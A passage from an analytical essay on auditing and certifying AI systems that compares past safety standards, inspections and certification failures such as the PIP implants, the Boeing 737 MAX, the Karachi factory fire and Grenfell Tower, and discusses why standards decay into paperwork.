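Thresholds are just as specific. A score limit for Alder's model depends on what novices and trained biologists can do. Birch's auditor has to judge whether two missed reviews are material, meaning serious enough to matter to the people who use the report. The institute's system of quality control might pass, as GAO's did, but that would not show whether any particular model was dangerous.

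The achievable level of assurance also differs. Birch's reviews are past events that should have left records, so reasonable assurance seems possible. Alder's claim is about something its model cannot do, and a model's outputs vary between runs. Brown notes that auditors have not agreed how many outputs make a sufficient sample. Alder's evaluator may be able to justify only limited assurance.

Sanctions differ most. Alder could delay its release, and a regulator could fine Birch. But if a minister could cut the institute's budget after an unwelcome finding, the penalty would undermine the independence that the reviewers came to check. A parliament would be a safer forum than a minister. For criteria on independence, reviewers could draw on INTOSAI's *Cross-cutting Report Peer Reviews on Independence* (2024), which covers reviews that compared audit offices' working conditions with international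 standards.

Finding reviewers would be harder, because the international network of AI measurement bodies has only ten members. They could arrange reviews so that no two members review each other, but they would still be assessing close colleagues with whom they run joint tests.

### Is the list too general to be useful?

A list that fits a virus test, a company policy and a government office may reveal very little about any of them. Birch could meet all seven requirements with an easy claim, such as that it updates its safety framework every year. Its auditor could fix the criteria, keep good records, declare every interest and publish an accurate report, and the hospital would still learn nothing about whether the model was safe. Companies might start to prefer claims that are easy to audit. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of auditing as "an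 active process of making things auditable".

ISAE 3000 gives some protection against this. Under the standard, criteria that omit what users need are incomplete, and practitioners may ask whether a company is reporting on its good programmes and leaving out more significant ones with worse results. They should also consider who chose the criteria. But Birch is paying the practitioner who makes these judgements.

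Accountability depends on procedure as well as content. A forum, in Bovens's sense, has to be able to question the company and judge its answers. If Birch must state its claim precisely, the hospital can see that the claim is empty and ask for a better one. If Birch's auditor must fix the criteria in advance, Birch cannot redefine "review" after missing two. Even a strict threshold does little good if a company can move it after the test or publish only the results that pass.

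This reply holds only if somebody asks the questions and the auditor does the work properly. Financial auditing has far more detailed shared procedures than these seven requirements, yet they have not guaranteed quality. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey of regulators who inspect audit firms in the six largest international networks. The regulators found problems in 47% of the audits they inspected in 2014, 26% in 2022 and 35% in 2025. These figures cover only the audits that regulators chose to inspect, and a problem with an audit does not show that the client's accounts were wrong. Still, problems in about a third of inspected audits are a poor result for such detailed procedures.

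The seven requirements would therefore work better as a common set, supplemented by separate standards for each object of assessment. A law could apply them to every assessment and leave metrics, thresholds and sanctions to more specific rules. STREAM already supplies some of the reporting detail for chemical and biological tests. Where no specific standard exists, readers of an assessment that met all seven requirements would know what the assessor did and found, but a regulator should not treat meeting them as a pass.

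## When have safety standards reduced harm?

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. This gap is a reason to copy those industries only if the scrutiny made people safer. Many industries did become safer after adopting standards, but their materials, machines and laws were often improving at the same time, so measuring a standard's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

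### The boiler code

When a steam boiler ruptures, the hot water inside flashes into steam and can bring down a building. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which publishes a boiler code, says thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe in the nineteenth century. Most explosions drew little attention outside the places where they happened. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, no American state had a legal code for boilers in that century.

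Insurers started inspecting boilers before most governments did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together, and it could refuse to cover any boiler its inspectors thought unsafe. If they missed a crack and the boiler exploded, the company might have to pay for the damage. But owners who bought no insurance could avoid these inspections.

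On 10 March 1905, an older boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It killed 58 people, injured 117 and levelled the factory. Massachusetts then wrote rules for boilers, and other states began to write their own. This created a problem for manufacturers, because a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in another.

ASME began work on a common boiler code in 1911. The first edition, a 114-page book dated 1914 and published in 1915, set out rules for building boilers and calculating the pressure they could safely carry. ASME is a professional society, so its code had no legal force until states and cities wrote it into law, which they did one at a time. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities formed a national board, partly so that one state could accept a boiler inspected in another. Insurers' inspectors still did much of the checking,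 but they now applied shared rules that had legal force.

Boiler explosions later became rare, and the code very probably helped, because thicker plate and stronger joints directly increase the pressure a boiler can hold. An inspector can also test a boiler safely by filling it with cold water and raising the pressure above its working level, since a boiler that fails this test leaks instead of exploding.

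But this history doesn't show how large the code's effect was, because other changes may also have reduced the harm from boilers. Steelmakers were learning to produce more uniform plate, and welding later replaced rivets. Factories also replaced their steam engines with electric motors, so fewer people worked near a boiler. Insurers had been inspecting boilers for almost fifty years before the code appeared. A fair test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early and states that adopted it late, using reliable counts of both explosions and boilers. Invention & Technology, a magazine of engineering history, describes the code as a de facto international standard since 1972, which is good evidence that engineers trust it but not a measure of how many lives it saved.

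Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894, when fire insurers in Chicago backed a small laboratory, run by the engineer William Merrill, to test electrical equipment. Electric lighting had created a new kind of fire risk, and the insurers wanted accurate results because they would pay for the losses. The laboratory later came to depend on fees from manufacturers, who have a different interest in the results. Its growth shows that a market for safety testing can exist without a government creating it. It is much harder to say how many fires the laboratory prevented, because wiring rules, fuses and building methods changed too.

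### Inspections chosen at random

The best measurements come from workplace safety, where governments have sometimes randomly chosen which workplaces to inspect. Without random selection, the effect of an inspection is hard to measure. Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so the drop can be mistaken for an effect of the inspection.

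Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones in the same industries and regions. Injury rates at the selected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. These estimates are imprecise. The data are reasonably compatible with reductions of 2.1% to 17.7% in injury rates and 8.3% to 51.3% in costs (95% confidence intervals). The researchers found no evidence that the inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business.

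In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the researchers measured injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of companies' own injury logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so a firm could become safer and still record more injuries. An inspection gives firms no new reason to change how they record compensation claims. The fall in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

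In a review, the US Department of Labor treated the study as a well-conducted non-experimental one and rated its evidence as "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but not selected, so they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a selected firm. Levine therefore slightly overstated the study's rigour in telling Congress that it analysed the inspections like a clinical trial. The department also noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

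A larger study by the same three researchers avoided this problem because OSHA, the federal safety agency, had used a lottery to decide which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The study covered 13,251 of these workplaces, both selected and unselected. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, reports that selection reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years. For workplaces that were inspected, the estimate was 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

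This estimate is probably too low, because OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that the lottery did not select within the next three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published analysis of the same lottery, estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. That is three times the number in the foundation's summary. The longer period accounts for some of the difference, and an adjustment for the later inspections may account for much of the rest. Either reduction seems worth the roughly $3,400 that an inspection cost OSHA. The paper also estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by targeting the workplaces where inspections would help most.

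These studies measured the effect of inspections rather than the standards themselves. Inspected and uninspected firms had to follow the same safety standards, so the difference between them shows what enforcement added. The standards must have had some value, because enforcing useless ones would hardly prevent injuries. But the studies cannot show what the standards achieved where no inspector came. They also leave out injuries prevented by firms that fixed hazards because they feared an inspection, so the whole system may have prevented more injuries than the studies show.

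### Why certified firms can look safer than they made themselves

Under most standards, firms choose whether to seek certification rather than being selected at random. Better-run firms may be more willing to seek it or may find it cheaper to get. Because of this selection bias, certified firms can have fewer accidents than others even if certification changed nothing.

Selection bias can distort even a comparison of the same firms before and after. Levine gives an example based on OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise workplaces with good safety records and admit only those with injury rates below their industry's average. In the example, the programme's methods have no effect, and 100 firms with average injury rates adopt them. Two years later, some firms have had fewer injuries by luck and others have had more, and only those with fewer can join. Members will then have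 low injury rates and a record of recent improvement, both of which look like proof that the programme works.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, an international quality management standard, with similar ones that did not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. The standard may not have caused these differences, because matching can only account for what researchers can observe. A company with ambitious managers, for example, might both adopt ISO 9001 and grow. Even if the standard caused the whole fall in injury rates, the effect was small, which is unsurprising because ISO 9001 is not a safety standard.

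ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management. A certified site must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems. It does not have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer laws. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities covered by clean air law, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. Certified facilities were breaking the rules 11.4% of the time in 2000 and 2001, compared with 12.5% for the others, a difference of about four days a year.

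Potoski and Prakash then used a statistical model to adjust for each facility's past record, size, inspections and likelihood of joining, and estimated that certification cut the time in violation by about 25 days a year. Most of the claimed benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. The model implies that, without the certificate, certified facilities would have done worse than the others, so selection would have hidden the benefit. This is possible because the facilities most likely to join had middling records, and those that the government inspected more often were also more likely to join.

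Still, accepting the result takes a good deal of trust in the model. One version assumes that a plant's emissions affect its legal compliance only by making it more or less likely to join, although Potoski and Prakash say that their result does not depend on this assumption. The timing is also awkward, because a plant certified in late 2001 counted as certified for violations from early 2000. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that other voluntary programmes might deserve some of the credit.

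*Covenants with weak swords* (2005), a separate paper by Potoski and Prakash on more than 3,000 facilities, examined emissions rather than rule-breaking. It found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others, after similar adjustments. But Potoski and Prakash also cite a study by King and Lenox which found that another voluntary scheme, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, did not appear to reduce its members' emissions. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) compared countries and found that the effect of ISO 14001 depends on how strict a country's own regulation is.

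One way to reduce selection bias is to study firms that were required to take part. In the 1990s, 14 American states had planning laws for toxic chemicals like the Massachusetts one described earlier. *Are management-based regulations effective?* uses data on just over 31,000 plants to compare those in the 14 states with those elsewhere, and finds a measurable improvement in environmental performance. States that pass such laws may differ from states that do not, and the plants reported their own releases. Even so, this is better evidence for management rules than a comparison of volunteers, and it suggests that compulsory planning can help even when plants do not have to follow their plans.

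### Hospitals

In ISO/IEC terms, hospital "accreditation" is certification by a private body. American hospitals that want payment from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, can usually choose between accreditation and an inspection by their state.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used records of more than 4.2 million Medicare patients to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states had reviewed. The Joint Commission, the largest private accreditor, had approved 2,847 of the accredited hospitals. Crist reported for Reuters Health that the study found no difference in death rates, and that patients of accredited hospitals were only slightly less likely to return to hospital soon after going home.

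Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, told the Wall Street Journal that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation, in remarks that the Advisory Board (2018) reprinted. If those hospitals had better results for other reasons, accreditation should have looked more effective than it is, yet the study found very little benefit from it. Every hospital in the study had faced some inspection, so the finding does not show that inspecting hospitals is useless. Private and state inspectors may have been equally effective or equally ineffective.

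Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, replied that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation aims to improve. Pellegrini cited 170 articles with statistical analyses, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. The point about measures is fair, but the count is weaker evidence than it seems. If most of those articles compared hospitals that chose accreditation with hospitals that did not, they could all share the same bias, which more articles of that kind would not remove.

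*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. The studies that linked accreditation to fewer deaths covered only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish one, and other studies found no link. Some of the favourable studies compared hospitals that met more of the accreditor's standards with hospitals that met fewer. Well-run hospitals would probably meet more standards and have fewer deaths even if the standards had no effect.

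The choice of accreditor seems to matter even less. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals approved by the Joint Commission with those approved by its competitor DNV, and found a statistically significant difference on one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure. With 24 tests at the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result.

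### Conditions that recur

Boilers and dangerous workplaces have three features in common. Their failures are easy to see and identify, as when a boiler explodes or a machine crushes a worker's hand. Inspectors can check for physical causes of the harm, such as a thin boiler plate or a missing saw guard. The inspecting bodies also have either power over firms or money at stake, since a safety agency can issue fines and a boiler insurer pays for what its inspectors miss. Certified products have still failed, and these few cases cannot prove that all three features are necessary. State laws on toxic chemicals seem to have helped with much weaker enforcement, although people could still count the pounds of chemicals a plant released.

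Hospitals only partly meet these conditions. Deaths are easy to count, but each may have dozens of causes, and much of what accreditors check is procedure.

AI meets only some of the conditions under which safety standards have reduced harm. A company will notice if a model deletes its files and can probably trace the cause, but the victims of an attack may never learn that a model gave the attacker useful advice. No instrument measures a model's tendency to deceive. Evaluators who work under AEF-1 or the AI Evaluator Forum's letter can neither fine a developer nor stop a release. Insurers could supply the financial stake, as they did for boilers, but they would need enough claims to know what to charge.

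AI also lacks an equivalent of California's compensation claims, which recorded harm independently of the inspected firms' own logs. If only developers record their incidents, a stricter standard could raise or lower the count by changing how much they report, even if harm stays the same. A regulator could inspect AI developers at random, as California did with firms, but 409 inspected firms were only just enough to distinguish a 9% fall in injuries from no effect, and there are far fewer frontier developers. Random inspections among the thousands of hospitals, banks and other organisations that use AI would be more likely to show whether inspections reduce harm.

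## How did certified products and workplaces come to fail?

Inspections and boiler codes probably saved lives, but people have also died in certified aircraft, factories and buildings. Four failures left enough evidence to reconstruct what the certifier knew: a French company's breast implants, the Boeing 737 MAX, a clothing factory in Karachi and the cladding on Grenfell Tower in London. The evidence varies in quality. Grenfell had a long public inquiry, while much of the information on Karachi comes from campaigners and from companies defending themselves.

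### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone unapproved for medical use. About 300,000 women received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). Under EU law, PIP needed a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a government, to approve its quality system. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, and PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

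TÜV argued that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process and that it was never required to check the implants, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV.

According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), a French appeal court ruled in 2021 that TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made.

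Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany who had her implants removed, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed PIP. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. However, it had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages.

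French courts disagreed about TÜV's liability for years. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest court quashed that ruling. In another case in 2021, the Aix court became the first French appeal court to find TÜV liable, according to its own statement (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). *Prothèses mammaires PIP : le certificateur TÜV à nouveau condamné*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that TÜV's lawyer cited a contrary ruling from Versailles a month earlier. According to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025), the highest court accepted in 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts.

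By then PIP had been in liquidation for more than a decade. Euronews (2021) reported that another of TÜV's lawyers suggested the victims were pursuing TÜV because it was solvent. The lawyer may well be right, and PIP did commit the fraud. But a certifier that might have to pay for what it misses has a reason to inspect more carefully, as boiler insurers did.

A French regulator's inspection exposed PIP in March 2010, after an abnormal number of implants had ruptured. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, now requires notified bodies to audit makers of such devices without warning at least once every five years and to test a sample of their products. PIP used the unapproved gel for most of a decade, so even audits this infrequent would have given TÜV a fair chance of finding it.

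### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it has limited staff and has delegated part of the work to manufacturers for more than 50 years. On the 737 MAX, much of this work went to "authorized representatives", Boeing employees whose duty was to act for the FAA. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

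The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS acted on a reading from one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. False readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

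Boeing had known of the danger since 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them did.

The FAA also lost track of MCAS as Boeing changed it. In March 2016 Boeing let the software work at lower speeds and move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. A few hours later, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the investigators could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the change many times and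 that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. But an international review found that the certification plans still described the old version.

The FAA at first retained approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated both approvals in the last months before certification. In January 2017 it rejected one analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

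Even so, the FAA and Boeing followed the established certification process, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). The OIG made 14 recommendations, and its website lists two as still open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models. Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification in December 2020.

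### The Ali Enterprises factory

SA8000 is a standard for working conditions that belongs to Social Accountability International, an American non-profit. It covers nine areas, including health and safety. Factories normally hire and pay a certification body to assess them. The Italian firm RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, on 20 August 2012. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 workers. The building had barred windows and only one open exit, according to a press report summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors certified Pakistani factory as safe before disaster*.

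RINA never visited the factory, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. It subcontracted the audit to a company called RI&CA, which did the work in June and July. The accreditation body SAAS had accredited RINA but not RI&CA.

RINA says that photographs taken after the fire suggest substantially different conditions from those at the time of the audit. This may be true and still be a weak defence. Aleem Ahmed, who worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that it installed fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. If he is right, conditions changed after the audit because the factory had staged them. Staging is a less likely explanation for the window bars, which are harder to remove for a visit.

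The factory's German customer, KiK, had also arranged checks. According to KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), an independent third party audited the factory four times, the last time in December 2011, until it reported no remaining fire safety problems. Two sets of auditors had therefore passed the factory in less than a year.

In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. No auditor could have predicted the arson, but workers need a way out however a fire starts. RINA suspended its SA8000 audits in Pakistan within days of the fire, and says that SAAS later revised the standard significantly, especially on fire safety.

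### Grenfell Tower's cladding

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats, and killed 72 people. It spread quickly mainly because of cladding panels with a polyethylene core. Arconic sold the panels as Reynobond 55 PE, and they had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) explains how Arconic obtained the certificate.

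Builders could fix the panels flat with rivets or hang them on rails as folded "cassettes". In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms for Arconic. The riveted panels appeared to earn Class B, a European fire rating that official guidance accepted for tall buildings. An Arconic manager later wrote that the company had got this result by "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was releasing too much heat. Arconic dismissed this as a rogue result, did not repeat the test at the time, and told customers that its panels were Class B in either form.

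Arconic needed a BBA certificate to sell panels for British housing. On the application form, the BBA asked for all relevant data from the previous three years, and the contract required Arconic to disclose its test data. Arconic sent the BBA its test result for riveted panels but never the one for cassette panels, the type used on Grenfell Tower. The inquiry concluded that Arconic had concealed the cassette test deliberately and dishonestly. According to the trade magazine Building, Arconic's president denied this and said the BBA could have found out about the test in an audit.

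The BBA also made serious mistakes. A senior employee said that clients decided what the BBA would assess, and that it would not object without good reason. The laboratory's report on the riveted panels limited Class B to that form, yet the BBA's certificate covered both forms without distinguishing between them. The certificate also said that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface". Class 0 was a British rating, and the BBA had suitable test results only for a fire-retardant version of the product. Arconic's manager reviewed at least three drafts, and the BBA accepted his wording each time.

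Official guidance made this easier. It allowed either Class 0 or Class B on tall buildings, which made the two ratings look interchangeable. A note explained that they were not, but it could have been clearer.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise flats in England. The inquiry also recommended that manufacturers be required to disclose a product's full testing history, and that certificates be required to include all the test results that support them.

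### The cases compared

| Case | What the standard covered | What the certifier saw | Who chose or paid the certifier | What it missed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | The maker's quality system | What PIP showed it on announced visits | PIP | Unapproved silicone | Unannounced audits and sample tests |
| 737 MAX | Airworthiness of the aircraft | Largely analyses that Boeing staff wrote and often approved | The FAA delegated the work to Boeing, which paid its own staff | What MCAS could do after one sensor failed | A new certification law |
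| Ali Enterprises | Working conditions, including safety | The factory on audit days, through a subcontractor | Normally the factory | Poor escape routes | A revised section on fire safety |
| Grenfell | Fire ratings and other properties of the panels | The better of two test results | Arconic | The failed cassette test | A ban on combustible walls in new high-rise flats |

### Four causes

The standard may have omitted the hazard, the certifier may have seen only selected evidence, a conflict of interest may have weakened its judgement, or the company may have deceived the certifier. Most of these failures had more than one cause, and each cause needs a different remedy.

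The 737 MAX is the clearest case of an omission in the rules, because Boeing could comply without reporting the ten-second test. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of the rules. A stricter product standard would have helped PIP's patients much less, because the silicone was already illegal. EU law did not require the certifier to go and check it.

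Selected evidence played a part in all four cases, although for Karachi this depends largely on one worker's account. The BBA relied on tests that Arconic had commissioned, whereas evaluators with access to an AI model can run their own. But they can test only the version they receive. If a developer supplies one version and releases another, the finding may not apply to the version customers use, just as the riveted test did not show how the cladding on Grenfell Tower would behave in a fire.

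It is harder to show that conflicts of interest caused the failures. PIP and Arconic chose their certifiers, but so do thousands of companies whose products are sound. The best direct evidence is Boeing's 2016 survey, in which 39% of the authorized representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The BBA clearly deferred to Arconic, but it may have done so because it lacked expertise rather than for the money. The project manager who handled the application told the inquiry that fire performance was not his field, and the BBA asked an outside fire specialist for advice on one question but went ahead without it.

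PIP and Arconic deceived their certifiers. Boeing's conduct is more disputed. At a 2013 meeting, its staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found it difficult to tell whether Boeing's later silence about MCAS was deception or poor judgement. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

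No certifier can be expected to catch every lie, but these deceptions were not very sophisticated. TÜV could have compared gel purchases with output, and the BBA could have asked why it had no fire test for cassettes. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor of an AI company could rule out significant deception only at the highest of their four assurance levels, which is not yet feasible. An auditor who falls well short of that can still make deception much harder.

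### Are notorious failures a biased sample?

Certifiers can fairly object that nobody holds an inquiry into a certified product that worked. In an invented example, a scheme approves 10,000 products and five of them kill someone, but without the scheme 50 would have. An investigator who studied only those five would find missed warnings in each and might call the scheme worthless, although it had prevented 45 other fatal failures.

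The safety record of US aviation gives this objection some support. According to the FAA, deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights fell by 95% in the two decades before the MAX crashes. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. The FAA was delegating certification work throughout, so anyone who blames delegation for the crashes also has to explain this record.

But the record is weaker evidence for the current system than it looks. The present form of delegation took full effect only in 2009, and many of the aircraft flying in those years were approved earlier. Two Boeing models developed under it, the 787 and the 737 MAX, were later grounded over safety concerns. Better training and navigation may also explain much of the fall in deaths.

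Judging certification by counting disasters can also make it look better than it is. After the Grenfell fire, officials found similar cladding on more than 400 other tall buildings in England. Most of these had never had a serious fire, so a count of disasters would have missed them. Arconic's president accepted that without Grenfell the cassette test would probably have stayed secret.

Safety might have been worse without certification. PIP would have had to hide its gel from one fewer outsider, and Ali Enterprises might never have put up a fire extinguisher, even for a day. But people relied on the certificates. KiK says it placed its orders in good faith. An article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) argues that neither KiK nor the factory's owners had an incentive to improve safety, because the factory already had a certificate. Arconic sent its BBA certificate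 to Grenfell's cladding contractor, which passed it on to the main contractor and the architects. Without it, they might have asked harder questions, or bought the same panels anyway.

The four cases show that a valid certificate does not guarantee safety, and they illustrate in detail how a hazard can get past a certifier. They cannot show how often this happens or whether certified products are more dangerous than others. Hindsight also makes the certifiers look worse, because an investigator who knows about the fraud will go straight to the gel invoices, while an auditor at the time had to choose what to check from a whole factory's paperwork. Estimating how often certification fails would require drawing certificates at random, including many with no known problem, and rechecking the products and workplaces they cover.

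## Why do standards turn into paperwork?

A standard can also fail without a disaster or fraud, when a company writes the required policy, keeps the required records and passes its audit, but its daily work stays much the same. Sociologists, accounting scholars and economists have explained this in different ways, and a rule that prevents one kind of paperwork may not prevent another.

### Policies that never reach the work

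*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that organisations adopt many procedures because society regards them as proper. Customers, courts and investors see a company with a safety programme as responsible and one without as negligent, whether or not the programme makes anything safer.

These procedures then get in the way because they are general and don't fit every case. Suppose Birch has promised to review every release of its model. A large customer needs a fix on Monday, but the reviewer is busy until Thursday. Birch could abandon the rule, follow it and lose the customer, admit that it doesn't work or promise to reform it, but it would lose business or trust with any of these choices. It is easier to keep the rule, release the fix on Monday and have the reviewer sign on Thursday. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. It doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith,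 and managers keep it going mostly by not checking too closely.

Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling where outsiders cannot easily judge what an organisation produces. They contrast firms whose output buyers can evaluate with schools, research units and government departments. The safety of an AI model is more like the quality of a school in this respect. Meyer and Rowan set out a theory without testing it, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations perform worse overall, since staff who maintain formal appearances may also work hard informally to make things run.

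Research published in 2011 compared the environmental performance of facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, with that of uncertified facilities. It found no significant difference overall. Among the certified facilities, only those that had implemented the standard well performed better than the uncertified ones.

This might explain why studies of ISO 14001 disagree, because the certificate would look more effective in a sample with more thorough facilities. Thorough implementation may not itself reduce pollution, since a well-run facility might both implement the standard thoroughly and pollute less anyway. But a customer who saw only the certificate could not tell how thoroughly a facility had implemented the standard.

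### Auditing what leaves a record

An audit should expose decoupling, and sometimes it does. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations would try to keep inspections superficial, because a thorough one might damage confidence in the organisation. They add that outsiders often cooperate. Accreditation agencies and government departments may accept an organisation's credentials at face value, which is less trouble than checking its work.

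The accounting scholar Michael Power took this further in *The Audit Society* (1997). Since the early 1980s, Britain and North America had added medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits to financial ones. Power traces this growth to political demands for accountability and calls the results "rituals of verification". Auditors can rarely observe the work itself, so they tend to examine the organisation's systems for controlling it. An audit can then reassure the public even if it reveals little about quality, as when PIP's certifier approved a quality system and never examined the gel.

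Audits can also change the work they examine. Suppose one of Alder's engineers spends three days following a hunch about a model's odd behaviour and finds nothing. A colleague spends those days running 200 standard tests and filing the results. Only the colleague has produced something an auditor can count, so Alder's managers may start to prefer standard tests, even if engineers find the worst problems by following hunches.

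Power's argument is easier to illustrate than to test. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three criticisms of it. Critics said that it relied heavily on Britain, that it did not explain what keeps these practices going, and that it "sampled on the dependent variable", meaning that it drew on cases where auditing had already become a ritual. Anyone who judges certification by its disasters makes the same sampling mistake. In later work on audit trails, Power has tried to explain what keeps the practices going, while accepting that audit trails can also be valuable.

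### When a policy counts as proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that courts often accept policies that companies adopt for appearance as evidence of compliance. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. They responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. As these spread, managers and lawyers came to equate having them with complying. Employers' lawyers then made that argument in court, and judges began to accept it, although none of the anti-discrimination statutes required any particular structure. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates help to determine what it means.

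*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. It measured how often judges showed "deference", which means treating the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, without examining whether it works. Deference rose from 20% to 30% of federal trial court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s to more than 35% by 1999, and from none of the appeal court opinions before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

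These percentages come from *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), which used the same data to study who won. In one case, an employee testified that she and her co-workers were too afraid of retaliation to use the complaints procedure. The court still found for the employer, stating that "any reasonable policy will do". After adjustment for other features of the case, each policy or procedure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of even a partial victory for the employee. The reduction was only slightly larger, about 70%, when the judge had examined the policy and found it adequate.

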